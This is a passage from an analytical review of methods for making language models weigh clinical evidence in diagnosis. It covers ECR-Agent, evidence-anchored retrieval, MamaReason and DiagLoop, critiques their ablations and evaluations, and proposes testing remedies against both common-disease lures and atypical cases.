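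Removing the editing step lowered Llama's accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. The ablation used 30 cases, so the drop was six cases, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if no case had changed from wrong to right.

You and colleagues also report that the edits lowered the model's confidence in its diagnosis in 79% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the set of cases. They take this as a sign that the specialists had found the important evidence. However, they counted only comparisons in which the diagnosis stayed the same after the edit, and they made no comparable edits to unimportant findings. Rewording alone can shift a model's probabilities, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the evidence.

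None of the three sets has pairs, so the method has no trap rate. One would be interesting to see because a model that ignores a changed finding on MedEinst may also ignore it in a case the model edited itself. The probability gap would then wrongly make the finding look unimportant.

### Would the remedies hold up when the common disease is right?

A remedy that makes models respond more strongly to unusual findings could lower the trap rate but make the opposite error worse. The base cases would partly reveal this, since a system that abandoned typical diagnoses would lose accuracy on them, and neither ECR-Agent nor evidence-anchored retrieval lost an appreciable amount. But the base cases contain no details chosen to lead the model away from the right answer. Nadkarni and Omar's cue study includes such details, and no one has published results on it for any of these systems.

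ECR-Agent would probably do badly there. A recent trip to Nigeria separates malaria from a viral infection better than a cough or a fever does, so the system would probably treat it as a pivot. Its final prompt ranks a disease with a matching pivot above one supported only by general features, and gives no weight to how common either disease is. Chen and colleagues defend the approach with the maxim that "one proven contradiction outweighs a thousand probabilities". The maxim holds for proven contradictions, but a trip abroad, like an old blood clot, only changes how likely a diagnosis is.

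Evidence-anchored retrieval has a milder version of the problem. A search for how travel to West Africa changes the management of a fever would return advice about malaria. That advice is useful for deciding what to rule out, but it could also push the model towards the lure.

MamaReason's training may have biased it in the same direction. Of its 1,000 reward vignettes, 571 were emergencies, 397 were urgent and only 32 were routine. Adewuyi and colleagues also penalised the model for calling an emergency routine, but gave partial credit for some errors that overstated urgency. These priorities are sensible for a maternal-health service with scarce doctors, but they also make a model more likely to predict serious disease. MamaBench has few cases in which nothing is wrong, so its scores would barely show this bias.

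The multi-agent method has slightly better evidence on this point. One of its three test sets covers real emergency patients with common abdominal conditions such as appendicitis, and You and colleagues report gains on it as well as on a set that includes more rare diseases. So the editing did not simply push models towards rare diagnoses, although these patients' records had no added lures.

*DiagLoop* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) builds both kinds of case into training. One model generates cases from clinical guidelines, a separate checker rejects those that contradict the guidelines, and a small model learns from the rest. Some edits change the cause of the illness and therefore the diagnosis. Others add a distracting finding, hide a finding or reveal one, and the diagnosis has to stay the same. Across ten categories of disease, the resulting model got the whole chain of reasoning right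 5.5 percentage points more often than the best conventionally trained alternative. However, the guidelines describe how diseases present, and the method does not teach the model how common each disease is.

The instruction to respect base rates halved the frontier models' lure rate in the cue study, but no one has tried it on MedEinst or MamaBench, where it might lead models to dismiss the finding that should change the diagnosis. Testing each remedy on both kinds of pair, with the same underlying model, would show whether it improves how the model weighs evidence or only reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. ECR-Agent and the base-rate instruction would be the natural remedies to test first because they push models in opposite directions.
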